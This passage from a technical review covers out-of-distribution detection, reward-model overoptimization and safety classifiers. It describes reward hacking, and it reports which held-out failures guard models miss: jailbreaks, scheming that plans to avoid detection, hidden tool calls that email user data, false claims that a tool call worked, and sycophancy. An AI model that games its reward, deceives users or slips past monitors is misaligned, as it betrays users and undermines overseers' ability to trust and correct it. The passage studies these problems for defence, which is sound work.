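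| Nearest neighbours | 0.393 | 0.594 | 0.706 | 0.756 | 0.815 | 0.653 |
| AP-OOD | 0.880 | 0.681 | 0.918 | 0.864 | 0.991 | 0.867 |

Perplexity was slightly worse than guessing on annual reports, and both older distance methods were clearly worse than guessing on 4chan posts. AP-OOD had the best mean and stayed above 0.5 throughout.

AP-OOD's lead over perplexity is much smaller at the low false alarm rates that a review team would want. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of familiar texts, AP-OOD missed 56% of novel texts and perplexity missed 59%, averaged over all five collections. AP-OOD did worse than perplexity on 4chan posts (88% missed versus 73%) and annual reports (91% versus 87%).

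Results on other tasks varied widely. For a model that summarises news articles, AP-OOD missed an average of 5% of unfamiliar texts, compared with 28% for the best earlier method. For a translation model, the improvement was smaller, from 77% missed to 70%. Hofmann and colleagues note that large language models pose further problems because their developers often keep the training data secret, and the data is so broad that text clearly outside it is hard to find.

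### Likelihood ratios

An input can have a high likelihood because it fits the training data or because any model would find it easy to predict. A likelihood ratio tries to remove the second reason by subtracting the log-likelihood under a background model p₀:

S(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

Ren and colleagues proposed this likelihood ratio for deep generative models in 2019. They trained the background model on copies of the training data with some pixels or DNA letters changed at random. These changes damage the meaningful patterns but keep much of the general statistics. Subtracting an image's compressed file size also gives a likelihood ratio, with the compressor as the background model. The results of that method varied greatly with the training set.

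The method assumes that the background model captures what familiar and unfamiliar inputs have in common. Choosing a background model amounts to guessing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like, because the ideal one would match the distribution those inputs come from.

The relative Mahalanobis distance applies the same idea to features. It is an input's squared distance from the training data minus its squared distance from a background collection. Hofmann and colleagues tested it on the translation model, using general web text as the background. The mean AUROC rose from 0.710 for the plain Mahalanobis distance to 0.792. AUROC rose from 0.745 to 0.962 on passages from the Koran but fell from 0.605 to 0.301 on legal text. Relative to the web text, the legal passages looked more like training data than most of the training data did.

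### Disagreement within an ensemble

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The training data forces the networks to give similar answers on familiar inputs, and the hope is that they will differ elsewhere. One common measure of their disagreement is

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average H(prediction)

where H is the entropy of a prediction. Here are three pictures shown to an ensemble of cat-and-dog classifiers.

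| Picture | Predictions | Average prediction | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred pet | All say 50% cat | 50% cat | 0 bits |
| Aeroplane | Half say 98% cat, half say 98% dog | 50% cat | 0.86 bits |
| Aeroplane with a tailfin like a cat's ear | All say 98% cat | 98% cat | 0 bits |

The first two pictures get the same average prediction, and only the disagreement among the networks distinguishes them. The method fails on the third because all the networks learned to rely on pointed ears. Networks with the same design and training data are likely to rely on the same features.

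Ensembles have worked better on corrupted pictures of familiar objects than on new objects. In Ovadia and colleagues' 2019 comparison, they were among the best methods for keeping confidence realistic as corruption increased. Ensembles of generative models have been less dependable, as the attempts with five Glow models showed. An ensemble of five also takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network.

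### Reconstruction error

A model that has learned to repair or compress familiar inputs may do it badly on new ones. To use a diffusion model this way, one adds noise to the input, has the model remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original:

error(x) = ‖x − D(x + σε)‖

Here ε is random noise, σ sets its strength and D is the denoising model. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this error to identify new actions for agents that learn from a fixed record of past actions, because such agents tend to overestimate the value of actions that aren't in the record. An action counts as new if its error is above a chosen percentile of the errors on the recorded actions.

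Suppose the record shows drivers passing an obstacle by steering fully left (−1) or fully right (+1), equally often. Driving straight ahead (0) is new and would hit the obstacle. A single bell curve fitted to the record would be centred on 0, so straight ahead would count as the most familiar action. The best possible denoiser for this record returns tanh(y/σ²) for a noisy action y. The table shows what it does when ε is 0.5.

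| Noise strength σ | Original action | After adding noise | After removing noise | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 (familiar) | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0 (new) | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1 (familiar) | 2.50 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0 (new) | 1.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

With weak noise, the denoiser pulls the new action towards a familiar one, and the large error shows that the action is new. Strong noise hides whether an action was left or right, so the denoiser returns something near the middle, and the new action gets a smaller error than the familiar ones. Wang and colleagues draw noise strengths at random and report that combining several is more robust than using one.

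Their agents outperformed earlier ones on standard benchmarks, but that is only indirect evidence that the detector works, because the method also rewards new actions that look promising. In the Invisible Gorilla study, which offers a more direct test, a diffusion-based detector was the only one of the 40 methods whose AUROC didn't drop for unlike colours in any of the three skin-image tests. Reconstruction probably works worst on simple inputs. A plain grey square is easy to restore whatever the model was trained on, for the same reason that image models give it a high likelihood.

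### Training on sample outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced outlier exposure, which trains a classifier on sample outliers in the expectation that what it learns will carry over to others. In OpenOOD, it had the highest AUROC on the harder outlier images for CIFAR-100, at 0.883 against 0.803 for plain softmax confidence. Zhang and colleagues attribute this result to the similarity between the training outliers and one of the test collections. On the easier outlier images for a 200-class version of ImageNet, outlier exposure scored slightly lower than plain confidence, at 0.890 against 0.901.

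When no examples of unfamiliar text are available to train a detector, a language model can generate them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 to generate such text and trained a classifier of toxic comments with an extra class for anything unfamiliar. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar comments, the classifier missed none of the maths or programming problems, while softmax confidence missed all of them. It missed 10% of film reviews and 13% of statements about minority groups. With a classifier of harmful answers, tested on other kinds of harm, the method missed 56% in one test and 66% in another. Abbas and colleagues trained a separate detector for each kind of unfamiliar text, so the results are better evidence of how the method handles expected kinds of novelty than of how it handles surprises.

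Lee and Kang measured how much detectors learn about novelty in general and how much about the particular outliers they are trained on. They first ran the usual check, training each detector on half of an outlier collection and testing it on the other half. Then they trained it on the other collections and tested it on the one left out. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Detector | ImageNet, same collection | ImageNet, new collection | CIFAR-100, same collection | CIFAR-100, new collection |
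|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, no outliers | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Linear detector on 13 summary measures | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Linear detector on all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the largest gain disappeared with a new collection. On CIFAR-100, the detector that looked best under the usual check did worse than VarRatio, which had no prior exposure to outliers. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation collection, as many researchers do, did not cause this problem.

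For linear detectors, Lee and Kang derive the size of the loss:

loss of separation = ‖Δ‖ × (1 − cos θ)

Δ is the displacement of the new collection's average features from the average for familiar inputs, and θ is the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the training outliers. No separation is lost when the two displacements point the same way, and half is lost when they are 60 degrees apart. Across 274 combinations of networks and inputs, the predicted and measured losses of separation had a rank correlation of 0.973.

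The loss is greatest when the detector is given information about which familiar class an input is close to. For example, it might learn that the outliers in a texture collection tend to lie near the class "honeycomb", which doesn't help it detect other kinds of outliers. When Lee and Kang removed this information by sorting each input's distances to the classes, the average loss in AUROC on ImageNet fell from 0.083 to 0.031.

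### Whether any detector leads

Zhang and colleagues found no single best method in OpenOOD. ASH, which prunes and rescales a classifier's features before computing a score, is among the strongest on ImageNet. The table gives AUROCs for some of the methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10, harder | CIFAR-10, easier | ImageNet-200, harder | ImageNet-200, easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.833 | 0.901 |
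| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.619 | 0.747 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.824 | 0.939 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.848 | 0.890 |

The novel images in these tests all come from new categories. Zhang and colleagues added images of familiar categories in new styles or with image damage, which a detector should accept. The AUROC of most methods on the harder ImageNet images then fell by more than ten percentage points, and that of softmax confidence fell from 0.760 to 0.608. The detectors were flagging changes in style or image quality as new content.

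The benchmark leaves out generative methods, including likelihood ratios and reconstruction error, because they hadn't yet worked at the scale of ImageNet. Its results suggest that better features help. A classifier built on DINOv2, a large network pretrained on unlabelled pictures, beat a conventionally trained one in every detection test. But DINOv2's training set was so broad that it may have included some of the supposedly new categories.

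Krumpl and colleagues used OpenOOD's software for a larger test of how training affects detection. They tested 21 detectors on eight collections of unfamiliar pictures, using the 56 classifiers, which share the ResNet-50 design but were trained with different methods. The kind of unfamiliar picture explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the particular pairing of detector and classifier explained another 21%. Even the best detector overall, SCALE, had an average rank of 5.15 out of 21.

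Many of the top detectors did best on the standard version of ResNet-50, on which researchers usually develop them, and did worse on classifiers trained with newer methods. GRAM was steadier and ranked near the top, although it did poorly in the original OpenOOD results. Its better ranking may be partly due to the test images, since Krumpl and colleagues included handwritten digits, clothing and artificial images. They also found that detection improved with classifier accuracy only up to the standard model's level, then got slightly worse on average, so an improved classifier may need a different detector.

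The table summarises what each signal requires and a case in which it fails.

| Signal | Training data | Model internals | Several models | Sample outliers | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Yes, to compute the mean and covariance | Yes | No | No | Changes in features that already vary a lot |
| Nearest neighbours | Yes, stored for every check | Yes | No | No | New categories that resemble familiar ones |
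| AP-OOD | Yes | Yes | No | Optional for training, but used to choose settings | Annual reports, and low false alarm rates |
| Likelihood ratio | Yes, to train the main model | No, only likelihoods | Two | Sometimes, for the background model | Novel inputs unlike the background data |
| Ensemble disagreement | Yes, to train every member | No | Yes | No | Features that mislead all members alike |
| Reconstruction error | Yes, to train the reconstructing model | No | One extra model | No | Simple inputs, or the wrong amount of noise |
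| Outlier exposure | Yes | Yes, to retrain the model | No | Yes | Outliers unlike the samples |

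## Reward models scoring outputs unlike their training data

Developers use a reward model's scores to train a language model. As the language model changes to score higher, its answers stop resembling the ones the reward model learned from. This training process therefore produces the unfamiliar inputs, whereas those in earlier sections mostly came from outside, such as from another dataset or a new kind of question.

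Developers need reward models because people can't judge the millions of answers that a language model writes during training. People compare a much smaller number of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer.

### Scores trained only on differences

Each training example consists of a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer someone preferred. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted preference:

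P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts words with one that outputs a single number. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's actual choice. If answer a scores 3 and answer b scores 1, the predicted chance that people prefer a is σ(2), or 88%. The loss is 0.13 if the person did prefer a and 2.13 if they preferred b.

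A reward model trained on preference pairs learns only from the difference between two scores, so scores of 103 and 101 would give the same prediction and the same loss as 3 and 1. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change any predicted preference. A score of −2 may therefore be high for one prompt and a score of 5 low for another, and no score indicates that an output is unlike the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy and calibration on held-out pairs and by how it performs in use, because the raw score is not an absolute measure of worth.

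Like the pet classifier, a reward model comparing two answers has to divide 100% of the probability between them, even when both are in a language absent from its training data.

### Accuracy on shifted text

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model on unfamiliar text when nobody was optimising against its score. They gave a small public reward model pairs of summaries and made the text unfamiliar by machine-translating it into French, Spanish and German. They defined confidence as the larger of the model's two predicted preferences, and calibration error as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, computed over ten bands of confidence.

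| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries reduced accuracy about three times as much as translating the prompts. One likely reason is that both summaries share the prompt, so an error it causes in both scores cancels out in the difference. The model also seems to make little use of the prompt, since accuracy fell less than expected even when the prompts were random words.

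LeVine and colleagues also varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting and replacing random words. When they changed a few words in the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became more overconfident. When they changed many, confidence fell as well, and calibration was better than on the original text. The second result means little, because it is unclear which of two scrambled summaries people would prefer. The overconfidence after small changes is a bigger concern, because a language model in training also moves gradually away from the text the reward model was trained on.

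They then tried to detect the shift with an energy score, −log(e^r(a) + e^r(b)), in which low rewards indicate novelty. The score's AUROC was 0.728 for translated summaries, 0.631 for translated prompts and 0.771 for both. These results are better than guessing, but adding a constant to both rewards changes the energy score without changing any preference, so two reward models with identical preferences could give different results. The energy score would also be a poor monitor during training, because any highly rewarded answer would score as familiar.

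Newer reward models are often generative. *GRAM* (2025) describes a version in which a language model reads both answers and predicts a label for the better one. The label's probability serves as a score between 0 and 1. Other versions write a critique first. Keeping scores between 0 and 1 doesn't solve the novelty problem, because a probability of 0.98 still only reflects a comparison between two answers.

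Generative reward models may cope better with shift than models that output only a score. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, surveyed reward models for reasoning tasks and concluded that many still generalise poorly when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes, especially those that output only a score. In some reasoning tasks, generative models typically did better than scoring models built from the same language model. The generative models' accuracy as judges was closely related to how well the underlying model could reason, which suggests that they will be least reliable on problems it can't solve.

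Two benchmarks can differ in difficulty, so a lower score on the second doesn't prove that distribution shift hurt a reward model, nor does a higher score rule it out. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), the best reward model scored 76 on data from its training source and 83.2 on a supposedly unfamiliar benchmark, presumably because the unfamiliar comparisons were easier. LeVine and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on altered versions of the same pairs.

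### How optimisation creates the shift

Developers train a language model, called the policy, against a reward model. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers from it and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods favour good answers, but also answers that the reward model overrates.

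Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first consider the case where the score equals an answer's true quality plus independent random error. If both follow bell curves, the share of a higher score that reflects higher quality is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If true quality and the reward model's random error have equal variances, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Optimisation therefore improves quality less than it raises the score, but quality still rises with the score.

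Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the answers change. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training pairs. The reward model learns to reward length, and optimisation then makes the policy's answers longer and longer. At some point extra length stops helping, but the training pairs included no answers that long, and the reward model continues to reward length.

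### The rise and fall of true reward

Measuring this effect takes more human judgements than researchers can afford to collect. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and checked the gold score of the policy's answers.

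They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n sampling, we can calculate it directly. Rank all possible answers by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank u, while the best of n has density n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected answers gives

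KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For best-of-16 sampling, the KL divergence is log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats. This assumes that no answers tie, and Eisenstein and colleagues treat the formula as an upper bound.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two curves fitted the gain R in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

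The constant α reflects how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β reflects how strongly further optimisation offsets that improvement. Both can depend on the reward model's size and training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Here is the best-of-n curve with invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

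| Answers sampled | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 19.72 | 0.50 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. The proxy's score kept rising roughly in proportion to d, so someone watching only that score would have seen steady improvement. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

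They attribute the drop in gold score mainly to answers falling outside the proxy's training distribution. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate it from other causes. The gold model was also built much like the proxies, so it may share some of their errors and miss problems that people would notice.

The problem also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality.

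### How far more preference data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve. The expected gain over the original policy is then at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

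Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on M arises because nobody has compared most answers. In this model, the best estimate for an answer outside the comparisons is the average reward, so choosing it brings no expected gain.

The amount of optimisation that the data can support grows only with the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more nats of optimisation, enough for roughly ten times as many samples in best-of-n.

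Real reward models generalize from one answer to similar ones, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Aouad and colleagues tested the theorem's prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain closely followed the square root of log M, with R² values from 0.95 to 0.99. Plain log M fitted almost as well in several cases, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

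### Ensembles that share errors

An ensemble should help if separately trained reward models overrate different answers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a setup like Gao's with five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

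They compared three ways to combine the scores. Suppose all five models give one answer a 2, while another answer gets a 9 from one model and a 1 from each of the others. The second answer has the higher mean, 2.6 to 2, but the first has the higher minimum, 2 to 1. The third method subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. With a multiplier of 0.5, the second answer drops to about −2.5 and the first stays at 2.

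With best-of-n sampling, the two cautious methods prevented any fall in gold score, even at 12,500 samples, the largest number tested. With reinforcement learning, they reduced the fall, and adding a small penalty on KL divergence eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating the fall required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably limited the policy's improvement.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using preferences from people. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models for a given task and size were about equally accurate on familiar pairs, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But on two of the three tasks, reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from the same 16 answers more than half the time, a disagreement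 that could not be detected from their accuracy on familiar pairs.

On one summarisation task, ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs performed best. The summaries they chose beat the original policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models.

But all members shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against an ensemble, about 50% of its answers were formatted as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length on one task. On another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. If all five models give an overlong answer a 4, none of the three methods will lower its score. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate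 it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same way.

The two studies also measured success differently. Coste and colleagues used the gold model that had labelled the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues used both a large evaluator trained on the same preferences as the ensemble and a separate language model that was not. The separate model revealed more reward hacking, meaning high scores without real improvement. A reviewer whose standards come from the same data can miss the same faults. Some faults reach users, as with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

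### Updating the reward model during training

The most direct remedy is to collect new human comparisons of the current policy's answers. Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. If developers cover the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the true reward rises by an extra βd log k. This estimate assumes the constants stay the same in every stage, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

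Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to get some of this benefit without new labels. They retrain the reward model on the old pairs but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce:

weight = [π_now(a) × π_now(b)] / [π_old(a) × π_old(b)]

where π is the probability that a policy gives to an answer. If the current policy is three times as likely to write answer a and twice as likely to write b, the pair counts six times as much.

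Reweighting the old preference pairs to reflect the current policy's answers provably approaches the best available reward model for that policy as the number of pairs grows. Ordinary training may not, even with unlimited data, because a reward model that can't match human preferences everywhere will fit them best where the old policy's answers were common. With limited data, however, reweighting can't teach the reward model about a habit the current policy has developed if that habit appears in none of the old pairs.

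The method raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62.9% to 73.6% for one small model and from 80.5% to 89.6% for another. It isn't clear how much of this gain came from the weights. To keep them stable, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become a million times as likely counted at most 1.4% more. They also changed the KL penalty, which normally keeps the policy close to its starting point, to measure distance from the policy at the end of the previous stage. In a single run, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons, the changed penalty alone won 67.5%, and the full method won 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three.

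### Detecting over-optimisation

Other recent work tries to measure when a reward has become unreliable. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists methods such as ensembles, cautious lower bounds on the reward, randomly switching off parts of the network, and asking a language model for its confidence. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the reward when ensemble members disagree or human labels vary, and reports almost no safety violations with noise levels of 10% to 30%. Neither signal would reveal an error that all ensemble members and annotators share.

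*RewardUQ* (2026) compares such methods on accuracy and the quality of their uncertainty estimates, deliberately without training a policy. This makes the comparison cleaner but does not show whether the estimates remain useful once a policy is optimised against them.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) apply the Mahalanobis distance to the reward model's internal features. They first train the reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict which answer is preferred. Then they record the features of the policy's answers before reinforcement learning, and flag later answers whose distance from these would occur less than 1% of the time by chance. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the share of flagged answers stayed low early in training and rose sharply when reward hacking appeared.

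The method depends on the special training. In an ordinary reward model's features, outliers were more scattered and didn't reliably indicate hacking. GPT-4 also labelled the hacked answers from a list of known patterns, such as excessive caution and repetition, so the test might have missed unfamiliar kinds of hacking. And the distance is measured from the policy's earlier answers, which weren't the reward model's training data, so it measures how much the policy has changed and only indirectly whether the reward model can judge the result.

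Miao and colleagues also subtract the distance from the reward during training. They compared this method with training that uses a KL penalty, using Llama 2 7B as the model and GPT-4 as the judge. On helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the answers from the distance method in 57% of comparisons and those from the KL method in 13%. On harmlessness, the figures were 30% and 24%. But after training with the distance method, a low share of flagged answers is weaker evidence that the policy is behaving well, because training has directly pushed that share down.

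### Whether this is the same failure as reversed likelihoods

Over-optimised reward models and reversed likelihoods are different failures, but in both cases someone relies on a score for inputs where the training data did little to determine it. An image model gives house numbers a high likelihood, and a reward model gives an overlong answer a high score, because each applies rules that worked on its training data to inputs where those rules are misleading.

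However, a likelihood estimates how common an answer is, while a reward estimates how good it is, so there is no reason to expect unfamiliar answers to get low rewards. A high reward for an unfamiliar answer may be correct, since training with a reward model is meant to find answers better than the ones people compared. Even a perfect novelty detector would flag these improvements along with the errors. The explanations based on typical sets, entropy and coordinates also don't apply to reward models, because they concern probabilities and densities.

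Optimisation makes rare errors matter much more. The image models failed on house numbers that nobody had selected for high likelihood, but a reward model can look reliable on ordinary answers and fail only under selection. Suppose it gives an extremely high score to one bad answer in 10,000. A test on 1,000 random answers would probably miss the problem, and best-of-16 sampling would include such an answer only 0.16% of the time. Best-of-10,000 sampling would include one 63% of the time and would then choose it. Hein and colleagues produced the closest parallel among image models by adjusting noise until a classifier was 100% confident in it.

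The direction of the error is also harder to predict for reward models than for image models. Image models usually give higher scores to simple pictures, so subtracting the compressed file size sometimes helps. Reward models scored longer summaries higher on one task and shorter ones higher on another, so no single correction would fix both.

KL divergence avoids part of this difficulty because it measures how far the policy has moved without using the reward model's score. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve a similar result, so a safe limit for one method doesn't apply to the other. They also warn that a very small, well-targeted change to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially while barely increasing the KL divergence.

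## Safety classifiers tested on kinds of failure left out of their training

A guard model, also called a safety classifier, estimates the probability that a conversation between a user and a language model is unsafe. Developers run guards alongside their models to block replies or pass them to a reviewer. Like a reward model, a guard learns from labelled examples, so its training doesn't determine how it will rate a kind of failure missing from those examples. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a guard whose training data contains only successful calls to external tools, all labelled safe. When a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked, the guard still rates the conversation as safe, because it has learned that tool calls are harmless.

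### Restricting what the guard learns

It is hard to find out how often this happens with a commercial guard. Developers train guards on large collections of safety examples, which may include any kind of failure researchers already know about. A new kind would work as a test only until developers added it to the next guard's training data. Feng and colleagues avoided both problems by training their own guards on data that left out several known kinds of failure. They call the resulting benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

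The guards were trained on 85,164 labelled conversations. The user requests came from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. A language model wrote replies with a specified level of harmful intent, and a second model judged how harmful each reply actually was. The table lists the seven kinds of failure left out of training.

| Held-out failure | What goes wrong | Unfamiliar part | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
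| Jailbreaks | The assistant complies with a request written to get around its safety training | Request | 583 |
| Missing tools | The assistant uses a tool that doesn't exist, or claims that a failed call worked | Request | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool calls | The assistant secretly does something extra, such as emailing the user's data to a stranger | Request | 1,488 |
| Insecure code | The assistant writes code with security holes | Request | 1,998 |
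| Scheming | The assistant's reasoning reveals a harmful goal and a plan to avoid detection | Reply | 1,006 |
| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant flatters the user instead of telling the truth | Reply | 2,203 |
| Controlling | The assistant subtly steers the user into harmful choices | Reply | 1,499 |

To check that the failures were absent from training, Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of the data for them. It flagged most kinds of failure in under 3% of the guard's training conversations, but flagged controlling replies in 7.8%. They attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the checking model. The base models' original training text may also have described such failures. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a guard learns which behaviour counts as unsafe from its later, labelled training.

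Each detector's threshold was set to flag 1% of safe conversations from the familiar source, or about 22 of the 2,160 in the test set.

### What the guards missed

The table shows the recall of guards built on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. Three columns show results with a novelty signal added to the guard, and the last shows results with five guards instead of one.

| Conversations | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both | Five guards |
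|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% | 80.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% | 48.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% | 48.4% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% | 28.8% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
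| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Average of all eight rows | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% | 37.1% |
| Average of the seven held-out failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% | 29.5% |

Feng and colleagues' published averages, such as 38.8% for the guard alone, include the familiar unsafe conversations. On just the seven held-out kinds of failure, the guard caught 31.3%, about a third of its recall on familiar ones.

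Recall on controlling replies is probably high because they resemble the training data. In one example, the assistant advises a customer without a receipt to lie to the shop and make a scene, which is the kind of ordinary bad advice that a collection of harmful replies is likely to contain.

The five-guard ensemble takes the highest of its members' scores, so it can catch a new failure if even one member gives it a high score. It did slightly worse than a single guard because its members' scores were highly correlated. Taking the maximum also raises the scores of some safe conversations, so the threshold has to rise to keep false alarms at 1%. Reward-model ensembles had the same weakness when their members shared errors.

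Feng and colleagues also asked a general instruction-following model to rate each conversation from 0 to 100 against a set of written principles. With Gemma 2 9B, this method caught 50.1% of familiar unsafe conversations and an average of 13.6% of the held-out failures. With the five other base models they tested, it caught none of either. Safe conversations occasionally got very low ratings too, so a threshold that kept false alarms at 1% flagged almost nothing.

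### Why the novelty signals helped where they did

Feng and colleagues combine the guard and the novelty signal in a weighted sum:

combined score = guard score + λ × novelty score

The weight λ on Mahalanobis distance is the largest that doesn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so the choice doesn't depend on any held-out failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 5. An ordinary safe conversation with a guard score of −4 and a distance of 60 gets a total of 2 and passes. An unsafe conversation that the guard wrongly scores at −4, at a distance of 95, gets 5.5, so the detector flags it. If the guard had been more confident and scored it at −6, the total would have been 3.5 and the conversation would have passed, because the guard's confidence would have outweighed the novelty signal.

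Perplexity helped most when much of a conversation was worded unusually. Sycophantic replies are an example, because a model trained on ordinary safe conversations assigns low probability to many of their words. A false claim that a tool worked may take up only a few words, which have little effect on perplexity averaged over the whole conversation.

The Mahalanobis signal measures how unusual a conversation's internal features are compared with those of safe training conversations. Feng and colleagues plotted these features for a larger guard and found that familiar conversations fell mostly along one line, running from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies fell along the same line, so distance added little to the guard's verdict. Tool deception and insecure code lay far from the line. The signal gave its largest *relative* gains on these two, but recall started at almost zero.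 The guard's recall on insecure code rose from 0.0% to 3.2%, while its recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%.

The choice of features made a large difference. The Mahalanobis signal raised the published average from 38.8% to 44.8% when it used features from the guard's last token. With features averaged over all tokens, or taken from the model before guard training, the average was no higher than 40.6%. Feng and colleagues compared these features on the held-out failures, so the 44.8% may be slightly too high.

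The gains also depended on the false positive rate allowed. Adding perplexity, Mahalanobis distance or both raised the published average by only 1 to 2 points at a rate of 0.5%, but by 4 to 12 points at 2%.

### Larger guards and more varied training data

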